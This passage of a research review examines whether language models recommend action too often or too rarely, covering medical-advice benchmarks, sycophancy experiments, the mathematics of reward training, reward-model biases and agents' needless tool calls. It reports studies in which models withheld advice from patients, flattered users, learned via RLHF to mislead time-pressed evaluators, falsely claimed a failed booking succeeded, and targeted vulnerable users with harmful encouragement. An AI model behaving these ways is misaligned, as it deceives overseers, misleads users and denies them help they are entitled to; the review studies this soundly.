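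The researchers also scored an imaginary model that only ever offered reassurance. It made at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 22% for the worst real model and 9% for the best. But two of the weakest models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, each made about 40 severe errors in total across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for the reassurance-only model. A model that recommends nothing already commits nearly every possible error of omission, so o4-mini and GPT-4o mini must each have made roughly 11 or more severely harmful recommendations.

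This is strong evidence that more caution can hurt patients, but it doesn't show that the models recommended too little overall. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost or wasted time, and they put many wasteful actions in an "uncertain" category that did not count as harmful. Restraint, the share of a model's non-harmful recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than uncertain, ranged from 44.6% for Llama 4 Scout to 69.3% for o3-mini. Even for the most restrained model, about three in ten of these recommendations had doubtful value. Ten physicians who worked through 30 of the cases did not differ significantly from the models on restraint.

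Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Prompts that made GPT-5 less restrained raised its safety score, but the same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already recommending freely. GPT-5's threshold for making recommendations in these cases seems to have been too high.

### Advice that models withhold from patients

Doctors wrote the questions in those consultations. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether patients get less complete answers than doctors do. Six models each responded ten times to each of 60 invented medical situations. Gringras, a physician, wrote most of the situations so that a cautious refusal would leave the person at risk, and kept only those that had triggered such caution in at least four models during pilot tests. The results therefore show how models behave when caution is likely to be a mistake, not how often this happens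 in ordinary use.

In one case, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and ten days of pills remain. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five graded answers, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation.

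The refusals are easier to defend than this contrast suggests. Claude warned the patient against stopping suddenly and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. It told the psychiatrist that ten days was too short for a safe reduction, a point that also appears in Gringras's own model answer. A doctor can also monitor the patient and adjust the dose, so it may be reasonable to give the doctor more detail. Claude recommended urgent medical help, so in the terms used for the tutor call it did not miss a case that needed action, though it withheld one specific kind of advice.

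Gringras scored harmful omissions from 0 to 4 and harmful statements from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful statements, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions, but this includes blank answers, nearly all of which had used up the maximum output length. Without the blanks, its average was 0.64, so a limit on output length can look like excessive caution.

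Twenty-two of the situations appeared in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. Excluding GPT-5.2, the average omission score was 0.38 points higher for patients. But Claude Opus 4.6 had graded these answers, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash graded the full set, the average gap was 0.22. The gap for Claude's answers fell from 0.65 to 0.06, and most of the remaining average gap came from Llama 4.

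The two graders also disagreed about what counts as an omission. Of the 551 answers that Claude graded as having some harmful omission, Gemini graded 477 as having none. Gemini's scoring rules didn't allow a high omission score for an answer that offered at least one practical way forward, so sending the patient to an emergency department could count as enough. Two physicians who used the same rules on 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Whether models withhold too much from patients therefore depends largely on whether a referral counts as an adequate answer.

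A checklist gave somewhat clearer evidence. For eight of the pairs, Claude checked each answer for specific actions that Gringras had listed in advance. Some of these actions, such as giving a schedule for reducing a sedative, were likely to conflict with a model's safety training. Models covered 82.0% of the actions in this group for doctors and 68.9% for patients. For the other actions, the figures were nearly equal, at 72.9% and 71.2%. This contrast would be expected if models hold back particular kinds of advice from patients, but with only eight pairs it could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

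### Approval in personal advice

Personal advice rarely has a specialist panel to provide the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human answers instead, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Among answers that explicitly approved or explicitly did not approve of the user's action, they measured the share that approved. On 3,027 questions asking for advice, that share was 39% for human answers.

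The models approved in about 87% of cases, more than twice the human rate of 39%. News reports disagree about the size of this difference. The article's abstract says the models approved "49% more often than humans", which would normally mean a relative increase, from 39% to about 58%. But the article's main figure labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and the average difference on the advice questions is 48. The figure also gives differences for another set of questions where the human rate was 0%, and a relative increase from 0% cannot be calculated, so the numbers are percentage points.

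That 87% covers only the answers explicit enough to count, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027, so explicit approval occurred in roughly a quarter of all answers. The human answers were also unusual because they came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, according to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A friend giving advice in private might be more approving than either.

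The second set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so the human approval rate is 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In the third set, users described harmful or dishonest actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, and the models approved in 47% of the answers included in the count.

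Cheng and colleagues counted approval of both past and proposed actions, so these figures do not measure how often a model recommends something new. If someone writes, "I shouted at my sister and left. Was I wrong?" and the model answers, "No, you were protecting yourself," it endorses past conduct without recommending any action, and it may well have discouraged an apology. By the measures used for medical advice, this could be a miss, because the model left out a step that the situation called for. If the person asks, "Should I stop speaking to her?" and the model approves, it endorses a new action that the user proposed. A model that suggests cutting off contact when nobody has raised it makes an unprompted recommendation, like the needless tutor call. The results are therefore much better evidence of sycophancy than of a general tendency to recommend action.

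They also tested how approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

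Participants who received approval felt more strongly that they had been right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

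Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the approving model for similar advice. They also trusted that model more in the experiments that compared trust. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement of the conflict.

The experiments always compared approving answers with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approving. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving answers making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later repaired the relationship.

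### Why the direction varies

Differences between models explain only part of this pattern, because the same model can err in opposite directions on different tasks. Gemini 3 Pro recommended too much treatment when it read clinicians' descriptions of aneurysms. On the NOHARM consultations, it was among the more restrained models and left out needed actions more often than any other non-OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended treating 12 aneurysm patients whom the specialists would not have treated, yet refused to give a patient a schedule for reducing a sedative.

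Whether the same advice counts as an error can depend on the reference standard. Judged against the German tumour board, gpt-oss-20b requested far too many scans, but the physicians in NOHARM might have rated some of those scans as uncertain, which would not have counted as harmful errors. Results also depend on which cases a study includes. Most of the aneurysm patients needed no treatment, so models had many chances to recommend it needlessly. Gringras chose situations where holding back was likely to be wrong, and the Reddit posts all described people whom others had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o's excess in the student-advice audit also depends on a rule under which most students were left alone.

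Newer models have replaced nearly all of the commercial ones in these studies. The most recent tests covered ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no study included the leading models of December 2026. NOHARM offers only limited guidance about those models. In its tests, larger models and those that reason before answering tended to be more restrained, but newer models were not reliably safer. If that pattern has continued, current models may make fewer doubtful recommendations but also omit more of the advice that patients need.

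## How reward training can favour advice that people approve of

Reward training could make a model recommend action too often or too rarely, because it makes the model give more of the answers people tend to prefer. If people prefer being told to act when they can't check whether action is needed, training on their choices will make the model recommend action more often, whether or not the evidence supports it.

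### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formulas behind reward training. Raters choose between pairs of answers from the starting model, which developers have already tuned on examples, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB)

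Here sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a larger majority. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

Developers then adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they began, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Developers include this term because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

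starting probability × exp(r / β)

Real training only approximates this solution. Rafailov and colleagues propose a method that trains directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It has the same solution, so the example below applies to it too.

### An invented example

Suppose raters compare "do X", where X is a tutor call, with "nothing is needed" as advice about students like the one with an average mark of 68. The raters cannot check the evidence because they don't see the students' records, and they prefer "do X" by 60 to 40. The reward model fits this split best when the sigmoid of the gap between the two rewards is 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 in favour of X.

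Before training, the model recommends X on 30% of its runs for each of these students, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.429. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.405 / β). With β = 0.5 the factor is 2.25, which raises the odds to 0.96 and the share of recommendations to about 49%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and the share reaches 96%, although only a modest majority of the raters favoured recommending X.

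The same formula produces restraint if raters reward restraint:

| Raters who prefer "do X" | Reward gap | Share recommending X, β = 0.5 | Share recommending X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.405 | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 16% | 0.7% |

This kind of training shifts the model's threshold for making a recommendation but doesn't improve its ability to tell who needs one. Suppose the starting model recommends X on 80% of runs for students who need it and 30% for students who don't. The raters can't tell the two groups apart, so the reward gap is the same for both. With β = 0.5, recommendations rise from 80% to 90% in the first group and from 30% to 49% in the second. The miss rate halves, but the false-recommendation rate rises by 19 percentage points. Both before and after training, the odds of a recommendation are 9.3 times as high for students who need X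 as for those who don't. With β = 0.1 this ratio is also unchanged, but the model now recommends X for nearly everyone (99.6% and 96%), so we can infer very little about a student from a single answer.

The result is very different if raters can check the evidence. If they prefer X by 80 to 20 for students who need it, and reject it by the same margin for students who don't, training with β = 0.5 raises recommendations to 98% in the first group and cuts them to 3% in the second. Reward training can therefore improve a model's judgement or only make it recommend more often, depending on what the raters can see.

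The example also assumes that the model is undecided about each student. If it always recommended X for three students in ten and never for the others, training would change nothing, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. A model that is only nearly certain can still change. If it recommends X for a given student on 1% of runs, training would raise that to only 2% with β = 0.5, but to 37% with β = 0.1.

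Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this argument for agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward training based on people's choices. Training makes agreement more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model would write, agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than correcting answers. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) When training is very weak, this is nearly the same as having a higher average reward, but with stronger training the two conditions can differ.

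The difference matters when some versions of the same advice are much worse than others. For example, a model might have ten equally likely ways of recommending the tutor call. Raters prefer nine of them to "nothing is needed" by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is rude, by 99 to 1. The average reward for recommending the call is then slightly lower than the reward for "nothing is needed", so a developer who looked only at average rewards would expect recommendations to decrease slightly. Training with β = 0.5 instead raises them from 30% to 46%, because the model drops the rude version and uses the other nine more.

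### What raters prefer

The example assumes a 60–40 split. Studies of raters' choices have mostly examined agreement and confidence, so any preference for advice to act has to be inferred from those findings.

The evidence on agreement comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed 15,000 comparisons between answers from the AI company Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 24 features, such as whether they matched the user's views. That feature was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The 2023 paper separated agreement with views the user had stated from agreement with views the user had only implied, and warned that the separate estimates may be unreliable because the two were hard to tell apart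 statistically.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a preference. Raters may favour a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and choose the answer they think is right. They conjecture that, if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they do not test this. The conjecture seems plausible for advice, since someone who asks whether to take a step is often already inclined to take it, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving answers about their own conflicts more highly. But neither reason applies to the original tutor call, which involved no opinion to agree with.

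In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of confidence and uncertainty in several public datasets of raters' choices. Hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore had a small bias against hedging and no preference for emphasis.

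A bias against hedging favours firm answers, whether or not they recommend action. It favours "call her tutor today" over "a call might help", and "she needs no help" over "she is probably fine". This could explain why a model states a defensible recommendation too strongly. It is weaker evidence that reward training causes needless recommendations, unless the hedged answers are also the ones that advise waiting.

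Users take an answer without hedging to be certain. In another part of the study, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the first words of an AI's answer to each, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but when the AI hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. Users may well rely on a plainly worded recommendation as much as on one that claims certainty.

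### What reward models learn

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences in its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on questions about capital cities with plain, emphatic and hedged responses. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. The sigmoid formula converts the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements into a prediction that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters in the datasets had only a slight preference against hedging. The comparison is rough, because those raters mostly judged longer texts on other subjects, but a difference this large suggests the reward model overstated their preference.

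Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for exaggeration more carefully. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to strengthen that feature while changing the rest as little as possible. Three people compared each original answer with its rewrite, and the researchers checked whether four reward models agreed with the majority.

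Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than guessing. The presence of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The reward models' training data may be part of the reason. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

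A recommendation to call a tutor leaves more room for length, lists and loosely stated benefits than "no action is needed" does. A reward model that overvalues these features might therefore score the recommendation higher for reasons unrelated to the student. The study does not test this inference, and advice to act is not one of its five features.

Agreement was a partial exception, because the reward models preferred the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, though they often disagreed with people about which pairs it was better in. By contrast, the commercial language models tested as judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with a language model could introduce a bias that the raters did not have.

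To correct the reward models, the researchers added contrasting pairs of answers to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. This taught the models that adding the feature to a worse answer does not make it the better one. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary comparisons, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models changed little.

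The repair halved the gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the altered answers, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but reduced disagreement on individual pairs by only about a sixth. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models already favoured answers that agreed with the user less often than people did, and the added pairs widened this difference. A similar repair for needless recommendations would need pairs in which action is right as well as pairs in which it is wrong, or the reward model might learn to mark down all advice to act.

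Newer reward models have corrected some of these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, along with four recent ones. The older model favoured long answers, but several of the newer ones sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the bias towards length.

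The penalty for hedging persisted in all five. Each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure", and adding that phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Agreement with mistaken users persisted too. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in these shares of cases:

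| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% |

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias by finding a corresponding direction in the reward model's internal activations and subtracting that component. For hedging, this improved the reward models' judgement. They still preferred direct statements on questions they could answer, but now preferred hedged ones on questions they got wrong. For agreement, it mostly made the reward model less agreeable overall, and could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other problems.

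Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake over answers that correct it. For each question, the models scored 64 answers of each kind. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, so the models favoured the correction on most questions.

All four studies measured confidence, style or agreement. None compared a justified "no action" answer with a fluent but needless recommendation, although this would be easy to do. A researcher could take cases with known answers, some needing action and some not, write good explanations for both acting and not acting in each case, and see which the reward models score higher.

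### What training does with the reward

A reward model's bias affects users only if the assistant learns to exploit it. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. As predicted, when N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on questions where it favoured correction.

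Best-of-N can amplify even a tiny reward gap, because it selects the top-scoring answer however small the lead. In the tutor example, if every "do X" answer scores slightly higher than every "nothing is needed" answer, the selected answer will recommend X whenever at least one of the N answers does. If the model recommends X on 30% of runs, the selected answer would recommend it 76% of the time with N = 4 and 99.7% of the time with N = 16.

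Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when evaluators have too little time to check a model's answers. The model either answered a question about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, or wrote a program. Evaluators judged answers from before and after reward training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

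Training made people approve of the answers more often, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
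| Passages; general comparisons of chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first set-up, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random. The trained models became better at inventing evidence, selecting helpful quotations and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

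Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and tested them on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. On the passages, evaluators often chose "not sure" because this reward had not made the explanations more convincing. This suggests that models learned to persuade because the reward depended on what looked right, not simply because they received more training.

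The study used models with about seven billion parameters and questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure advice. But a rater who can't check a student's record is in much the same position as an evaluator with three minutes for a long passage, and a convincing explanation for a needless tutor call could win approval in the same way. The study gives no reason to expect training to favour recommendations to act in particular, because a model could learn to argue just as convincingly for doing nothing.

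In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model advised users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the model. During training, the model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and a much larger share of users tried the harmful activity.

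This is direct evidence that approval can teach a model to recommend an action it should advise against. But the researchers built the reward for harmful action into the simulation and call this set-up unrealistic, so the result doesn't show that real users would reward such advice.

In a second setting of the same study, the model learned to advise against acting. It tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to question whether the user should travel at all. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped and the model discouraged travel instead. As the formula predicts, it learned to give this advice because users approved of it.

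In a third setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed little or no change in the trained models, so a good score on such a test does not rule out this kind of advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

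OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial example. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged "impulsive actions". Urging impulsive actions is a kind of unsupported recommendation, while most of the other behaviours are closer to approval or agreement.

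The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a critical one but the users' ratings score it 0.4 higher, the agreeable answer's total reward is 0.1 higher, and training will make such answers more common.

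OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a sycophantic model is too good at winning approval.

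OpenAI's first correction was to change the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It did this late on the Sunday after the release to reduce the harm quickly, and started restoring the previous model the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, listed changes to both training and system prompts among the longer-term remedies.

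OpenAI's account supports the proposed mechanism, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible. The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI gave no results for a version without the new ratings signal. It also gave no before-and-after figures for how often the model urged people to act, and did not report how much the new system prompt reduced this.

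## Whether reward training is the cause

Reward training can make a model recommend action too readily, but that does not show that it did so in any particular model. To find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers have to test the model before and after each stage.

### A test that would separate the causes

Testing whether reward training is the cause requires three versions of one model: the base model, the version tuned on example answers, and the version that has also gone through reward training. Each version is given the same student records, including many for which the right answer is to recommend no action. If the false-recommendation rate is 30% in the base model, 32% after the examples and 55% after reward training, reward training accounts for most of the rise. If the three figures are 53%, 54% and 55%, most of the problem was already present in the base model.

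Unsupported recommendations could have causes other than reward training. Atkinson attributes them to the text that models first learn from, in which writers on education offer help far more often than they advise against it. Training on example answers could have the same effect, since the people who write them want to show an assistant being useful and may seldom write "nothing is needed". A model might also tend to adopt whatever its prompt suggests, or have a built-in bias towards acting that decides cases where the evidence is closely balanced.

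| Explanation | What the test should show |
|---|---|
| Training text | The base model already recommends too much |
| Example answers | The excess appears or grows after tuning on examples |
| Reward training | The excess appears or grows between the example-tuned and the reward-trained version |
| Adopting whatever the prompt says | The excess follows the prompt's suggestions, and shrinks when the prompt suggests restraint |
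| Built-in lean towards acting | The model acts even when the evidence it has registered is evenly balanced |

Two of the explanations, a habit of adopting suggestions and a built-in bias, describe how a model goes wrong but not when it learned to do so. Either could therefore be true alongside any of the others.

Base models are hard to test because they continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer letter.

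According to the same study, a researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that tuned models are harder to influence than they are. Suppose a base model prefers "no action" to "tutor call" by 1 unit of log-odds and its tuned version prefers it by 3. An adviser's remark that moves both models 2 units towards the call changes only the base model's answer, although it influences both equally. In the models tested, tuning made the preferred answer's lead about two to twenty times as large, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points.

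Even a clear increase in unsupported recommendations after reward training would not prove that raters' preferences caused it, because that stage also adds new requests and more training. A stronger experiment would train two copies of the same example-tuned model, one with rewards from raters who can see the student's record and the other with rewards from raters who can't. None of the studies below does this, and only one tests the model after example tuning but before reward training.

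### Training text and needless tool calls

Atkinson does not count how often text about education recommends help and how often it advises leaving someone alone. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, models that can use software tools such as a search engine or a music player. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that required a tool and on requests that lacked a necessary detail, where the right response was to ask for it. In one case, a user wanted something done in Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called the tool anyway.

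All six main models in the study were far better at calling a tool than at refraining from calling one. Qwen3.5-9B called a tool in 96% of the cases that required it, but asked for the missing detail in only 38% of the cases that required a question. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 99% and 6%. An agent that acts without the necessary details resembles a model that recommends a tutor call without a reason in the record, except that the agent should ask a question rather than do nothing.

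For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers also tested the base version. It made needless calls on 64.2% of the requests with missing details, compared with 60.4% for the tuned version. The published counts imply that the base version called a tool in about 98% of the cases that needed one, and the tuned version in about 96%. From these rates, d′ is about 1.6 before tuning and 1.5 after it, and the threshold rises from about −1.2 to −1.0. The combined effect of all the later training was to leave discrimination almost unchanged and make the model slightly less likely to call a tool.

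In this model, the readiness to act came before both example tuning and reward training. The study compares only the start and the end, so one of those stages could still have raised it and the other lowered it. The result fits Atkinson's explanation but doesn't confirm it. A base model that can call tools in the right format was presumably trained on many transcripts of assistants doing so, but the study doesn't measure how many of those transcripts end in a question. Not all models are this ready to act. Dong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9b rarely called a tool even when it should have.

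Shi and colleagues also looked for a built-in lean inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They identified components that were more active just before the model called a tool and others that were more active just before it asked a question. The margin, m, is the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted

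P(call) = sigmoid(β × m + β₀)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of calling a tool was 89% at m = 0. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, that probability would be 50% and β₀ would be zero. The probability fell to 50% only when m reached −0.53, where activity linked to asking clearly exceeded activity linked to calling. The other five models also had a positive β₀.

However, the evidence may not be balanced when the two groups of components are equally active. If the components linked to asking are normally more active, a margin of zero already favours a call, and β₀ partly reflects the choice of scale. The researchers found the offset with all three ways they tried of constructing the margin, and in 34 of 36 cases when they retrained the autoencoders with different settings. The offset is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one setting, but none of the scales defines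 what balanced evidence would be.

To test whether the offset causes needless calls, the researchers calculated the shift that would cancel it and added that shift to each model's activity while it answered. Qwen3.5-9B then asked for missing details in 55% of the relevant cases instead of 38%, but its rate of necessary calls fell from 96% to 92%. Five of the six models asked more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell slightly in both Gemma models.

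The experiment shows that these components influence the decision. It is weaker evidence that a fixed offset is the fault, because a simpler method did nearly as well. That method pushes the model's activity from its average state before a call towards its average state before a question, with no estimate of any offset. On a second set of 100 requests, four models averaged 82.75% accuracy with the simpler method and 83.75% with the calculated shift. (The researchers had tuned the strength of the simpler method for each model.)

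Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason before answering helped more. It asked for missing details in 59% of the relevant cases, up from 36%, and still made 96% of the necessary calls. The estimated offset did not shrink, so many of the needless calls seem to have happened because the model did not notice that a detail was missing. Better reasoning can correct that without changing the offset.

### Adopting what the prompt says

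A model could also recommend action because something in its prompt suggested it. In multiple-choice tests, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that every base model already moved towards an answer endorsed in its prompt. The base models moved further when the endorsement came from a professor who specialised in the topic than when it came from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. The researchers chose ten such comparisons and checked them on four sets of questions in each base model and its released descendants, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

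Much of this influence didn't depend on anyone endorsing an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Later training increased the extra influence of endorsements by professors and users in three model families and left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama-3.1. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore begins before reward training, although later training can strengthen it.

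Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users is part of a broader, mostly useful ability to revise answers in response to new information. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed such claims more often when they came from an expert or a reference work than when they came from the user, and more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. However, an unsupported claim from the user had more effect than the same claim from a neutral third party.

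The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which is evidence that the models were not tailoring each answer to please its reader. Reward training could still be the cause, because it could have produced a habit of agreement that does not depend on who reads the answer. The study did not compare these models with their base versions.

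Models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also tended to adopt fewer from sources described as trustworthy. When half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A model that rarely agrees with users may therefore be rejecting most suggestions whatever their source, rather than weighing evidence well.

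A pruning experiment suggests that part of this link lies in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights whose removal should reduce deference to users without disturbing ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions in each model. On new questions, Llama then gave up 37.5% of its correct answers under a user's influence, down from 57.4%, and Qwen gave up 29.4%, down from 51.3%. The pruning had little effect on performance on most unrelated tasks or on the models' ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

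But the pruned models also became harder to correct. The table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved each model towards the answer that the claim supported.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source supports the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of legitimate correction fell by 53%, more than the 35% fall in the influence of users' mistakes. The result was better in Qwen, where the influence of legitimate correction fell by 25% and that of users' mistakes by 42%. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours rely on some of the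 same weights, but not all.

This mechanism probably explains little of the approval that Cheng and colleagues found in personal advice. Pruning lowered Llama's score only from 92.0% to 91.3% on a test of how often models validate users who ask for advice. The mechanism also doesn't explain the original tutor call, since that prompt contained no claim to adopt and listed "no action" alongside the call.

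### Recommendations for and against acting

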